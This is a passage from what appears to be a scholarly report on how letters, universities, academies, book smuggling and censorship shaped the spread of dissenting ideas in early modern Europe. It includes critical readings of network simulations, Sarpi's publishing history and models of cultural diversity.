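The first row is a check, since letters cannot produce scientists twenty years before they are written. The simple comparison passes easily. The estimate in the right-hand column passes mainly because it is imprecise. It is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is already half as large as the estimate for three decades later. The instrument is also rather weak for grid cells. A standard measure of its strength lies between 8 and 14, below the benchmark of about 16 that the researchers cite for their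 analysis of individual aristocrats. In that analysis, the value is 365. Weak instruments can bias estimates and make margins of error too narrow.

The "near-doubling" of applied scientists is less dramatic than it sounds. Ten per cent more letters adds about 0.045 applied scientists to an average of about 0.055 per cell, or one extra person for every twenty-two cells. For inventors the increase is about 0.029, which the paper also calls roughly a doubling, although it would almost triple the average in the paper's own table.

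By the same estimates, going from no letters to one in a decade would add about 0.37 applied scientists, more than six times the average. It is hard to believe that a single letter had so large an effect, though each letter in the collection presumably represents many that did not survive or that editors left out. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Melillo and colleagues used language models to sort the letters by topic. The associations with applied scientists two decades later were 0.072 for letters on technology, 0.055 for science, 0.030 for politics, 0.022 for philosophy and 0.010 for religion. The estimates for philosophy and religion cannot be distinguished from zero. But the gap between science and philosophy is only 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.026 if the two estimates are independent, so this is not strong evidence that philosophical letters did less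 than scientific ones.

The data on notable people also include political activists and revolutionaries, whose share hardly changed before 1700 and peaked in the 1780s. The effect of letters on this group might have been a closer test of dissent, but the researchers estimated that effect only for applied scientists, inventors and people in commerce.

The choice of letters limits the study further. Electronic Enlightenment draws on scholarly editions of authors such as Voltaire, Rousseau, Locke and Newton, and its editors concentrated on people central to eighteenth-century intellectual life. The dissenters among them were very successful. The collection lacks letters that correspondents burned out of fear, and most letters by people whom nobody later thought worth editing.

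### How the Reformation separated the universities

A professor who moved to another university could explain his ideas in person. *Winners and Losers from the Protestant Reformation* (De la Croix and Morault, 2026) maps these moves from 1000 to 1793. It treats two universities as linked in a given period if at least one scholar had taught at both.

Between 1450 and 1522, 27.5 per cent of the links joined a university that would stay Catholic to one that would become Protestant. The share fell to 6 per cent in 1598–1684 and 4 per cent in 1685–1793. The network also became more fragmented within each religious camp. Before the Reformation, an idea took just over two moves on average to get from one university to another, but by the eighteenth century it took 3.6.

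At first, religious division increased movement between universities. Between 1523 and 1597 the average university had links to about eleven others, compared with about six and a half before the Reformation, because scholars were moving to places that shared their faith. An exiled professor might write to the colleagues and students he had left behind, so persecution created some connections between hostile territories. Once most scholars had settled on their own side, few had a reason to move to the other, and few would have been allowed to teach there.

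Protestant universities were mostly in the north and Catholic ones mostly in the south. De la Croix and Morault compared pairs of universities and found that distance and language contributed to the split between the two groups, and that religion had an additional effect. They then simulated the network with and without religious differences, and found that most universities would have been better connected without them.

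Well-connected universities also published more, and De la Croix and Morault think lost connections contributed to the scientific decline of many universities after the Reformation. They acknowledge that the relationship could run the other way, since productive universities attract scholars from elsewhere. Protestant universities published more after the Reformation, even though many had become less central to the network. They estimate that the Reformation's direct benefits to these universities outweighed the harm from lost connections. Other things evidently mattered too, and Catholic universities had further problems, such as censorship.

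This evidence complicates the argument that fragmentation and integration were separate advantages for Europe, because here a division cut the connections. The religious split gave a Lutheran heretic somewhere to flee from Rome, but it also made it much harder for him to teach in Bologna. Europe could have both advantages only if scholars had other ways to cross the religious border.

### Academies as bridges

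A university generally needed its professors to live in the town and teach, and often to accept the local church. An academy could elect a foreigner who neither lived in its town nor taught there, and he could keep his university post. *The quiet engine of progress* (De La Croix, Scebba and Zanardello, 2025) finds that only about 10 per cent of university scholars had more than one academic affiliation in their lives. Academies made multiple memberships common, and scholars could hold them at the same time.

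*Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio* (de la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello, 2026) gives the full analysis. Its data cover 88,792 scholars from roughly 200 universities and 150 academies, drawn from about 700 sources. Only about a fifth of these scholars have a Wikipedia page, so the data include many people who are now little known. The paper links two scholars in a given year if they belonged to the same institution and worked in similar fields.

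In 1500 about 52 per cent of active scholars belonged to the largest connected group, meaning that a chain of colleagues linked any two members. The share fell to 35 per cent in 1600. It then rose to 65 per cent in 1700 and 90 per cent by 1793, even though very few professors moved between Catholic and Protestant universities. Academies account for much of this rise.

To see how ideas might have spread, de la Croix and colleagues simulated them like infections. One scholar has an idea, and each year everyone who has heard of it may pass it to each of his linked colleagues with probability α. The chance that a particular colleague has heard it after $k$ years of contact is

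$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

Nobody recorded these conversations, so the researchers estimated α from their possible results. They simulated the spread of botanical realism, their term for the careful observation of plants in Leonhart Fuchs's herbal of 1542, and of the mathematical astronomy that Johannes Regiomontanus developed from the 1450s. They then looked for the value of α at which a city's simulated exposure to these innovations best predicted when it founded a botanic garden or an astronomical observatory.

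The best value for the chance that a colleague would hear the idea within a year was 0.45, which gives a 95 per cent chance within five years. At an institution of average size, ten percentage points more exposure went with a 23 per cent higher rate of founding a botanic garden and a 13 per cent higher rate of founding an observatory.

The estimate of 0.45 is less precise than it looks. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, is −652.6 at 0.45 and −653.3 at 1, where scholars pass on every idea every year. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the best, so it runs from roughly 0.3 to 1. The evidence does count against very low values, such as 0.1.

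### Easy to lose early, hard to lose later

De la Croix and colleagues describe the network as "locally fragile but globally robust". An idea could easily disappear in its first decades, when it depended on a few people. If it reached enough institutions, it could usually survive the loss of any one of them.

The researchers' best example of the network's fragility is Fuchs's herbal. Fuchs spent most of his career at Tübingen and declined offers from Denmark and Italy. His idea could last there for decades because younger colleagues kept replacing older ones, but the Thirty Years War effectively closed the university. The simulated escape route begins with Jakob Degen, who taught briefly in Strasbourg, where the idea could reach the physician Kasper Maliński. Maliński moved to the small Polish university of Zamość, where it could reach the mathematician Adriaan van Roomen. Near the end of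 his life, van Roomen joined the Accademia dei Lincei, a Roman academy to which Galileo belonged. The researchers report that the idea died out early in about nine runs out of ten.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both halves of the phrase can be true. An idea that has to survive four steps in a row, each with a 56 per cent chance of success, gets through about 10 per cent of the time. If it reaches ten institutions, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of closing, the chance that all ten close is about 0.1 per cent.

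The paper is inconsistent about the odds for Fuchs. It reports that nine runs in ten ended with almost nobody exposed to his idea, but also that average exposure levels off at 40 per cent, and both cannot be true. Either way, an idea's starting point mattered a great deal. The researchers tried eleven other scholars as the inventor of botanical realism, in cities including Oxford, Padua and Montpellier. In ten cases, nearly all the relevant scholars had heard of it by the end of the eighteenth century. It did not spread from Cracow, where the supposed inventor had no colleagues who moved elsewhere.

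They also removed parts of the network. The table shows the median city's exposure in 1793, calculated from the number of exposed scholars at institutions within 1,000 kilometres, with nearer institutions counting for more.

| Network | Botanical realism | Mathematical astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 377 | 455 |
| Academies link scholars, but only exposure at universities counts | 62 | 65 |
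| No academies | 0 | 23 |
| No Italian institutions | 0 | 0 |
| No institutions in the Holy Roman Empire | 0 | 434 |
| No French institutions | 281 | 347 |
| No British or Irish institutions | 285 | 334 |
| No Spanish or Portuguese institutions | 375 | 454 |

The second and third rows separate the effect of the academies' own members from the academies' effect on everyone else. With academies linking them, universities alone would have given the median city an exposure of 65 to mathematical astronomy. Without those links, the exposure would have been only 23, and botanical realism would have died out.

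In the simulation, both ideas survived the removal of France, the British Isles or the Iberian peninsula. Removing Italy ended both, and removing the Holy Roman Empire ended botanical realism. The 2025 column had concluded that removing a region would not completely stop ideas from spreading, so the newer results call for more caution. The German case is a poor test of resilience because Fuchs taught in the Empire, and removing it takes away his colleagues at the start. The Italian case is more informative because Regiomontanus also taught in Vienna and Bratislava, yet his astronomy still depended on universities such as Rome and Bologna to survive.

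The Jesuits had a large network that was poorly connected to everyone else's. They made up about 11 per cent of scholars after the order's foundation, but their universities rarely employed outsiders. Removing all the Jesuits lowers the median city's exposure in 1750 to botanical realism by only about 10 per cent and to mathematical astronomy by only about 15 per cent.

These simulations assume that ideas passed only between members of the same institution. Fuchs's herbal was a printed book, published in Basel, and a botanist could learn from it without meeting anyone from Tübingen. The frequent failure of his idea in the simulation therefore indicates how much books and letters added. Similarly, the Danish-Norwegian writer Ludvig Holberg mocked a Swedish professor's theory that Sweden was Atlantis, but in the simulation he has no chance of hearing the theory before 1753, the year before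 he died.

Shared membership can also overstate contact. Two professors in a small university town could hardly avoid each other, but a corresponding member of an academy might never have attended a meeting. The researchers exclude honorary members, but they use the same α for universities and academies because they lack the data to estimate separate values. If foreign members of academies were often strangers to one another, the simulations overstate how well academies spread ideas. When those members exchanged ideas, they often did so by post, so part of the spread attributed to academies in the simulations happened through letters.

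### Ideas that the authorities feared

Few powerful people opposed botanical drawing or trigonometry. De la Croix and colleagues studied a case closer to dissent by simulating the spread of scholastic theology from twelfth-century Paris. Cities more exposed to it by 1508 were more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600. The researchers suggest that this was a backlash, since Luther learned scholastic methods and then attacked them. If they are right, universities helped prepare a revolt by spreading the orthodoxy that provoked it. The correlation has exceptions, including Trier, which was the most exposed city in the sample but stayed Catholic.

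The same connections could also spread hostility to minorities. Scholastic theologians had given Christian prejudice against Jews a scholarly justification. The researchers found that plague outbreaks were more likely to lead to the persecution of Jews in cities with greater exposure to scholasticism, though this is again a correlation.

All four studies examine connections between scholars, but none tests whether the value of those connections depended on the number of independent rulers. Testing Mokyr's argument, which is about the combination, would require comparing the value of a new postal route or academy where one authority could punish everybody with its value where several authorities competed. The English reform shows that connection can help science under a single crown, but not whether the same post would have helped a heretic as much or made him easier to catch. The studies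 give much stronger support to the claim that useful knowledge benefited from integration than to the claim that dissent needed it.

Oldenburg's later letters to Spinoza suggest why results about science may not apply to heresy. In the 1660s he had willingly passed on Spinoza's disagreement with Boyle about saltpetre. When Spinoza told him in 1675 that he planned to publish the *Ethics*, which identified God with nature, Oldenburg advised him to include nothing that might seem to undermine religious virtue. He was willing to take some copies, but asked Spinoza to send them through a Dutch merchant in London and not to mention that he had received them. Spinoza then put off publication because theologians in the Dutch Republic had heard about the book and were complaining to the authorities. His friends published it after his death in 1677.

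## How banned books were printed abroad and brought back

Henry Oldenburg asked Spinoza to send the *Ethics* through a Dutch merchant in London, which was a common route for dangerous books. A letter could tell one reader about a banned argument, but merchants could bring hundreds of copies of a book across a border, and unlike most scholars they expected payment. An Italian history of a church council shows how this trade worked and which parts of it depended on rivalry between states.

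### From Venice to London

Between 1545 and 1563 the Council of Trent, an assembly of Catholic bishops, decided the Church's response to the Reformation. Pope Pius IV forbade anyone to publish commentaries on the council's decrees, and the Church restricted access to the council's records. More than half a century later, as McMahon and Marcus explain in *Beyond Sarpi*, no Catholic had published a history of the council.

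Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar, wrote a banned history of the Council of Trent. In 1606 Pope Paul V had placed Venice under an interdict, a ban on church services, during a quarrel over the limits of Church power. Venice engaged Sarpi to argue its case, and the pope excommunicated him a year later. Sarpi's main works all defend the state against interference by the Church, according to Infelise's *I libri di Paolo Sarpi, ovvero gli affanni del bibliografo*. The Venetian government had openly authorised his pamphlets about the interdict, but he published his history of the council in London.

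People long believed that Marco Antonio de Dominis, a Catholic prelate who had fled to England and joined its church, stole the manuscript. This story made Sarpi look innocent, and his associates encouraged it. The Biblioteca Nazionale Marciana's *Manoscritto e prima edizione* (2026) follows the historian Frances Yates in rejecting it. More probably, several couriers took a copy to London in instalments, with the support of King James I and the archbishop of Canterbury. Sending a copy made sense because the original was precious and full of corrections. The London text also differs from the surviving manuscript in many words.

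King James's printer, John Bill, published Sarpi's *Historia del Concilio tridentino* in Italian in 1619. The book had more than 800 pages, with a title that described it as an exposure of the tricks of the court of Rome. De Dominis signed the dedication. Sarpi appeared as "Pietro Soave Polano", an anagram of "Paolo Sarpi Veneto" that readers soon solved. McMahon and Marcus note that James wanted to call a general council of his own, so an account of papal scheming and Catholic quarrels suited him.

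James could protect Sarpi's book, but it was hard to sell abroad from London. English publishers lagged behind those of France, Germany and the Low Countries, and English books usually reached the Continent through the Dutch Republic, as Domingo Martín (2020) explains in *The Copy of Paolo Sarpi’s 1619 Historia del Concilio Tridentino*. The book needed other publishers, and within two years they had issued it in Latin, English, German, French and, in part, Dutch. Nathanael Brent's English translation, *The history of the Councell of Trent*, came out in London in 1620.

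### The fair at Frankfurt

The publisher Gottfried Tampach brought out the first German translation in Frankfurt in 1620, only months after the London original. In 1621 he reprinted the Latin version from London. Tampach had no press and paid others to print for him. He had already published Johannes Kepler, and from 1617 he issued works by Tommaso Campanella, who was still in jail in Naples. Campanella had given his manuscripts to a visitor, Tobias Adami, who took them to Frankfurt. Rivalry between France and Spain later helped Campanella himself, but his books had left Naples years earlier through Adami, who knew a publisher.

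Frankfurt was a good base for this work because of its twice-yearly fair. Booksellers brought books there as unbound sheets, which were cheaper to carry, and often swapped them instead of paying cash. Suppose ten printers from different towns each print 1,000 copies of a different book, keep 100, and give 100 to each of the other nine. Each printer goes home with 100 copies of all ten titles. If one of the books is banned, anyone who wants to destroy the edition has to act in ten towns.

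Catalogues let people order books from the fair without attending it. In 1564 the Augsburg bookseller Georg Willer began printing lists of the new books on offer, and others soon copied him. Scholars could find a title in these lists and order it through a bookseller or an agent, but censors could also use them to learn which books to look for.

Publishers of banned authors evidently thought the publicity was worth this risk. In 1708 a group of Geneva booksellers printed a catalogue for the spring fair. Infelise found that its Italian section offered Sarpi's history of the council, his treatise on Church property and his account of the Inquisition, all under the booksellers' own names. The imperial commission that inspected books at the fair answered to a Catholic emperor, but it either did not notice or did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

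### Lying about the printer

A printer who wanted to sell in Catholic countries often put a false imprint, or place of publication, on the title page. Infelise reports that Paolo Amighetti's new bibliography of Sarpi lists 226 editions from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Only 109 give a believable place, while 67 give one that is probably false, 39 give none, and the rest are uncertain.

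Sarpi's treatise on the Inquisition began as a confidential report to the Venetian Senate in 1613. It circulated across Europe in manuscript, and a printed edition appeared in 1638, supposedly from Serravalle in Italy. Scholars have matched its ornaments to those of a Geneva printer. At least ten more editions followed, most of them dated 1639, though some appear to have been printed decades later. Infelise suggests that printers repeated an old date and title because officials paid less attention to a book they had seen before.

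Governments used false imprints too. A 1619 pamphlet defending Venice's claims over the Adriatic named an invented German as its author and an invented city, "Eleutheropolis" (Freetown), as its place of publication. One of the people involved later said that the Venetian government's printer had printed it with paper and type brought from Germany. In France, Malesherbes, who directed the royal office for the book trade in the mid-eighteenth century, explained that officials sometimes did not dare to approve a book publicly but saw no reason to forbid it. In such cases they gave "tacit" permission, and the publisher named a foreign city as the place of publication.

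A foreign imprint is weak evidence that a book came from abroad. Counts based on title pages may therefore exaggerate how much dissent depended on other countries, since local presses printed some of these "foreign" books with official help. Such counts can also miss real imports, such as the Geneva edition with "Serravalle" on its title page.

### The way back to Italy

Publishers outside Italy produced 169 editions of Sarpi between 1619 and the end of the eighteenth century, while those inside Italy produced only 12. No edition appeared in Venice, his own city, between 1624 and 1720. Nearly all his Italian readers in those years therefore needed an imported copy, an older one or a manuscript.

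Merchants brought forbidden texts over the Alps along with their other goods. Catholic officials worried about a Protestant from the Palatinate who came to the fair at Bolzano with a pile of pamphlets labelled in Latin "for our Neapolitan brethren". In them, an Italian explained why he had left the Roman faith. Venice remained the main entry point for books from beyond the Alps, so Venetians could import Sarpi's history even though it was not printed there. The Venetian rabbi Leon Modena copied passages from it into his notebooks.

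Some readers did not need smugglers because the Church licensed them to read forbidden books. McMahon and Marcus studied requests for these licences and found that clerics, lawyers and bishops readily obtained permission to read banned works on the council. Most of these works were legal commentaries, which worried Rome more than Sarpi did. The system let the Church control who read a dangerous book without having to destroy it, but it would not have helped an artisan with heretical opinions.

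The Church could also suppress books by buying them. In 1719 the Venetian government secretly backed a new edition of Sarpi's works, including his history of the Council of Trent. Papal diplomats delayed it for about two years. Two volumes appeared in 1722 with a false German imprint and without the history. The pope's ambassador bought 300 of the 500 copies, which probably kept most of the edition from readers but also gave the printer a large sale.

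The table sets out what each stage of the journey required.

| Stage | What happened to Sarpi's history | Need for rival states | Need for shared channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving home | Couriers probably carried a copy to London | A court beyond the pope's reach | Trusted contacts between the two cities |
| First printing | The king's printer issued it in Italian | A ruler glad to embarrass Rome | Foreign readers of Italian |
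| Translation | Five languages within about two years | Little | Latin and willing translators |
| Reprinting | Publishers in Frankfurt and Geneva took it up | Cities that ignored the Roman ban | Fairs, catalogues and news of new books |
| Return | Copies reached Italy despite the ban | Some, since officials disagreed about what to stop | Trade routes and local sellers |

Rivalry mattered most for the first printing, and shared channels mattered most for nearly everything after it. Rivalry also did some harm later. Infelise thinks that Protestant enthusiasm for Sarpi made it harder to republish him in Catholic countries, because his books had come to be used against Rome. The French bishop Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet dismissed him as a Protestant in monk's clothing. When the Scottish bishop Gilbert Burnet visited Venice in 1685, he was sorry to find that few people there thought much of Sarpi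 and that nobody could show him the grave.

### Neuchâtel and the forbidden bestsellers

In the eighteenth century, French readers got many of their banned books from publishers just outside the kingdom. One was the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, founded in 1769. Neuchâtel was a small Swiss principality under the king of Prussia, so French police had no authority there. The firm printed books in French, many of them pirated from Paris publishers, and traded printed sheets with other Swiss houses, as booksellers did at Frankfurt.

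Its business letters survive in large numbers, and the historian Robert Darnton spent decades reading them. He describes porters who carried crates over the Jura mountains at night, and "insurers" who arranged the smuggling for a percentage of the goods' value and promised to pay if customs seized them. Sellers also hid forbidden sheets between the pages of harmless books. Booksellers and publishers called their most dangerous stock "philosophical books", and Darnton found that these often cost about twice as much per sheet as ordinary ones.

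The cost of seizures alone is easy to work out. If a crate costs $c$ to print and ship, and officers seize a share $q$ of crates, the seller breaks even at a price of

$$\frac{c}{1-q}$$

A smuggler who lost one crate in five had to charge 25 per cent more for the rest to recover the loss, and one who lost half had to charge double. If officers seized much less than half the crates, the rest of the markup went to things such as bribes, compensation for the danger of prison, and profit.

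In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Darnton used booksellers' orders to estimate what the French wanted to read. He identified 720 forbidden works in circulation between 1769 and 1789, and counted orders to Neuchâtel for about 28,000 copies of such books. Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *The Year 2440*, a novel about a reformed Paris of the future, came first with about 1,400 copies. A scandalous life of Madame du Barry, the king's mistress, came second with about 1,100, and Baron d'Holbach's atheist *System of Nature* came third with almost 800. Rousseau's *Social Contract*, the book people most readily connect with the Revolution, hardly appeared in the orders.

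Simon Burrows and Mark Curran re-examined the archive with a database, *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe*, released in 2012. It tracks around 400,000 copies of about 4,000 works that the firm bought and sold across Europe. Darnton had counted only forbidden books, so his list could not show their share of the trade. The full accounts also include large numbers of religious books, practical manuals, travel books and novels.

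Historians disagree about how well the papers of one Neuchâtel firm represent the whole market. Darnton argues that Swiss houses swapped so much stock that a bookseller could order almost anything from any of them, so the firm's orders reflect general demand. He also compared these orders with police seizures and other publishers' lists. Burrows and Curran reply that the firm mostly sold what it had printed itself, that its customers were not a typical sample of French booksellers, and that orders cannot be treated as sales.

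Each method seems suited to a different question. An order shows that a bookseller expected to find buyers, even if the book never arrived, so Darnton's ranking is useful evidence of which forbidden books people wanted, though poor evidence of how important those books were compared with prayer books. Dividing 28,000 by 400,000 would not give forbidden books' share of the trade, because the first figure covers orders from a sample of dealers in France and the second covers books moving all over Europe.

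The firm's later history shows that a government could hurt this trade without knowing any of the titles. In June 1783 the French foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered all imported books sent to Paris for inspection, even those bound for Lyon or Marseille. The detour made both legal and illegal imports slow and expensive. The Swiss trade with France suffered badly, although Neuchâtel was as independent as before and readers still wanted the books.

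### What kept a book in print

The people who first published or translated a banned book often acted from political or religious conviction. James I wanted to weaken the papacy, and Jean Diodati, who translated Sarpi into French, was a Calvinist minister in Geneva. The people who kept such a book in print for a century hoped to make money from it.

Geneva's publishers used Sarpi's name to sell books. In 1629, six years after his death, one of them advertised an edition of the history as "revised and corrected by the author". From 1676 others sold his shorter works in small volumes, each with its own title page, so that customers could buy them singly or as a set. They reprinted Machiavelli and the satirist Ferrante Pallavicino at about the same time. Of the 246 editions in Amighetti's bibliography, which runs to 1900, 33 are of works that Sarpi did not write. One of these forgeries went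 through 14 editions.

Printers also lost interest when demand fell. The bibliography records 60 editions of Sarpi's works in the twenty years from 1671 to 1690, but only 19 in the next thirty years. Infelise thinks people read Sarpi when his work was useful to them, usually during a dispute between a government and the Church. His treatise on Church property first appeared in 1675 and was his most successful work from then on. The Amsterdam publisher Hendrik Wetstein issued it nine times in French between 1685 and 1713.

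Smugglers cared about the price, so they carried pornography and court gossip on the same terms as atheism. In Neuchâtel all three counted as "philosophical". This helped dissenters, because a seller who disliked Holbach's opinions would still stock his books, and popular scandals helped to pay for the route. But smugglers had no interest in a heretic with only fifty potential readers, however important his argument. The trade also didn't favour the truth, since a false story about the king's mistress could travel as easily as a careful history of a council and might sell better.

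### Did the lists of forbidden books matter?

Mokyr claims that foreign printing and smuggling made lists of prohibited books "essentially meaningless", though he accepts that suppression succeeded in a few places such as Spain. As a claim about whether texts survived, this fits Sarpi's case very well. Rome banned nearly all his main works soon after they came out, yet few Italian writers of his time had as many readers in Europe. Infelise reports that the Church left Sarpi's treatise on the Inquisition off the Index because a ban would have drawn attention to it.

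Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied how the bans affected scholars who lived under them. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, they collected data on 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1749. They counted each scholar's publications in WorldCat, a catalogue covering thousands of libraries, and checked whether the Church had banned any of those publications. The table gives the median number of publications per scholar.

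| Period | Italy | All Europe | France | Spain and Portugal | Italian scholars censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 72 | 27 | 20 | 32 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 83 | 47 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 87 | 33 | 8% |
| 1610–79 | 40 | 59 | 61 | 15 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 62 | 6 | 5% |

The numbers are high because they include every later edition, so they measure lasting popularity as well as output. Italy fell behind after the Church introduced the Index, which also condemned dead authors. But Italy had other troubles in these years, including plague, war and the shift of trade to the Atlantic.

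Censored authors were also unusually successful. In 1470–1539 their median was about 1,180 publications, against 93 for all Italian scholars. By 1680–1749 the medians were about 170 and 27. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the gap narrowed because talented people increasingly chose safe subjects. It may also have narrowed partly because censors went after famous authors first and obscure ones later.

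To estimate the effect of the bans, they built a model in which each generation learns from the books it can find. Let $m_t$ be the share of books in generation $t$ that contradict Church teaching, and $\beta$ the share of those books that censorship removes. Their basic equation can be rearranged as

$$\frac{m_{t+1}}{1-m_{t+1}} = (1-\beta)\left(\frac{m_t}{1-m_t}\right)^2$$

The ratio of unorthodox to orthodox books is squared because it affects both the quality of the knowledge each kind passes on and the number of books available to learn from. A small loss therefore grows over time. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the share of unorthodox authors was 52 per cent in 1470–1539 and that $\beta$ was 18 per cent. With these rounded figures, the equation gives 49, 43 and 32 per cent for the next three periods, compared with their own estimate of 29 per cent for the last. Without censorship,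 the share would have risen to about 66 per cent.

They conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher without censorship. Half of this effect comes from the missing books and half from people turning to safer work. Italy's falling incomes had an effect only about a quarter as large. Because the 43 per cent applies to the log, the increase in publications themselves is much larger. A median of 27 publications has a log of 3.3, and raising that by 43 per cent gives 4.7, or about 112 publications.

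This large effect depends heavily on the model. Without censorship, the equation has a tipping point at 50 per cent. If unorthodox authors had started at 48 per cent instead of 52, their share would have shrunk even if the Church had banned nothing. The basic model also treats a banned book as gone, although publishers kept Sarpi's banned work in circulation. Blasutto and de la Croix report similar results when they allow for imperfect enforcement. They also cite a study of printed books and another of Venetian publishers, both of which found that censorship reduced publishing. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. Blasutto and de la Croix make no claim about economic growth.

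Mokyr can accept much of this, since he writes that societies in which orthodoxy won lost a great deal as a result. But "essentially meaningless" is too strong for Italy. Foreign printers could print a book that an Italian had already written, and merchants could bring some copies back, but they could do much less for someone who decided not to write one. Blasutto and de la Croix mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the seventeenth century who gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law. Nobody knows whether the censors influenced his choice, but if they did, printing abroad could not make up for the work he never wrote.

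## How much connection preserves variety: models and experiments

Links between places help an unusual idea find readers, but they also expose the people who hold it to what everyone else thinks. The merchants who carried Sarpi's history over the Alps could also have carried a defence of the papacy. Hume hoped that jealousy between neighbouring states would slow the spread of fashionable opinions. If he was right, a continent could be too well connected to keep its variety of opinion. Since the 1990s, political scientists, philosophers and anthropologists have studied this possibility with computer models and a few experiments.

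### Diamond's middle course

The best-known claim that innovation is fastest at some intermediate degree of fragmentation comes from the geographer Jared Diamond. In *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group* (2000), he argued that China was too unified, because one emperor's decision could end ocean voyages for the whole country. Columbus, by contrast, could keep trying European courts until one gave him ships. But Diamond thought a region could also be too fragmented, because India was geographically even more fragmented than Europe and, in his view, less innovative.

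Three regions are barely enough to draw a curve with a peak in the middle, and India differed from Europe in many other ways. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel Today*, an afterword to his best-known book, Diamond (2003) named the idea the "Optimal Fragmentation Principle". He added that the effect of division depends on how freely ideas and people can cross the borders, and on whether the fragments differ from one another. He also noted that the best degree of division for technology may be wrong for political stability or human happiness.

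Diamond's stronger evidence is about isolation. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. Tasmania's roughly 4,000 inhabitants never acquired the boomerang, which people on the mainland invented, and eventually stopped making bone tools. Diamond thought that a society with neighbours would usually have copied such things from them, including any it had given up.

His advice therefore covers both the number of groups and the amount of contact between them. He recommended an intermediate number, but in a version of the talk that Edge published he wanted the groups to keep "relatively free communication with each other". The models below mostly fix the number of people and vary the contact, so they test his advice about contact, which he supported with less argument.

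### Why neighbours become alike

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know why people still differ if contact makes them more alike. In his model, from *The Dissemination of Culture* (Axelrod 1997), a culture is a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, each with several possible traits. His book *The Complexity of Cooperation* gives an example with a hundred villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture has five features with ten possible traits each, so a five-digit number can describe it.

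At each step the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The probability that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, the first village copies one of the neighbour's traits that it lacks. For example, a village with culture 82330 and a neighbour with 67730 agree on the last two digits, so they have a 40 per cent chance of interacting. If the first village then copies the neighbour's 6, it becomes 62330, and the pair's chance of interacting next time rises to 60 per cent.

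In Axelrod's sample run, the hundred villages had settled into three cultures after about 81,000 steps. Nothing could change from then on, because neighbours either had identical cultures or had nothing in common and so could not interact.

Axelrod found that fewer cultures survive when villages can interact over a greater distance. The starting conditions partly explain this. Two random villages differ on all five features with probability $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. A village with four neighbours therefore has a 12 per cent chance ($0.59^4$) of sharing nothing with any of them. With twelve neighbours the chance is only 0.2 per cent, so nearly every village has a neighbour to copy, and each copied trait makes further copying more likely. The same arithmetic helps to explain why Axelrod found fewer surviving cultures when he added features, and more when he added traits.

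The change can also be abrupt. In *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model*, Stivala and Keeler (2016) varied how far away a village could find partners and found a critical distance at which the system switches between two kinds of outcome. If real societies behaved like this, the post could improve for a long time with little effect on variety, and then a further modest improvement could have a large effect.

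But the variety that survives in Axelrod's model is of limited use to a dissenter, because neighbours who differ have stopped communicating. Pluralism, as this report uses the term, requires that people can hear a minority view and may come to accept it. In the model, neighbours similar enough to hear each other's views move towards agreement, and the smaller culture usually disappears.

Catholics and Lutherans stayed apart after 1517, although Axelrod's model implies that they should have converged, since they shared most of their creed and often spoke the same language. They stayed apart partly because princes and churches worked hard to separate them. Axelrod deliberately left such authorities out of his model to see how much he could explain without them.

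His surviving cultures are also fragile. If villages occasionally change a trait at random, two neighbouring cultures will eventually share a trait, and then they can start to merge. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, made variety much more robust by letting several neighbours influence a person together instead of one at a time. Someone who deviates alone then conforms to the people around him before he can form a link with the neighbouring culture. Flache and Macy concluded that diversity across a society may depend on groups' ability to discourage their own members from experimenting.

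This result is a problem for anyone who admires Europe's religious map, because a continent of strictly Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist territories would vary a lot from place to place but have very few dissenters in any of them. Servetus, for example, was in danger from both Catholics and Calvinists.

### Giving up on the better method

Axelrod's villages copy a trait whether or not it is any good, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who look at evidence first. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) begins with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American physician E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach biopsies. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer people had known about Palmer's result,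 somebody might have kept looking.

In this kind of model, each scientist uses the method he or she currently thinks is better and shares the results with certain colleagues. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that five scientists know an old treatment works half the time. A new one works 60 per cent of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. Each starts with a belief, meaning the probability he or she gives to the new treatment being better. Those whose belief is above 50 per cent try it on ten patients. The others stay with the old treatment and so produce no evidence about the new one.

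Belief updating follows Bayes's rule. If the new treatment succeeds $k$ times in $n$ trials, a scientist who learns this multiplies the odds in its favour by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{n-k} = 1.5^{\,2k-n}$$

Five successes in ten leave the odds unchanged, while four successes multiply them by $1.5^{-2}$, or 0.44.

Now suppose the first round is unlucky. Clara and David each have four successes and Eva has five, a total of 13 out of 30, when the expected total is 18. In one version of the group, everybody hears every result. In the other, the five form a ring (Anna, Clara, David, Ben, Eva and back to Anna), and each hears only from their two neighbors.

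| Scientist | Belief at the start | Successes with the new treatment | Belief if everyone hears everything | Belief in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | did not try it | 8% | 16% |
| Ben | 40% | did not try it | 12% | 23% |
| Clara | 55% | 4 of 10 | 19% | 19% |
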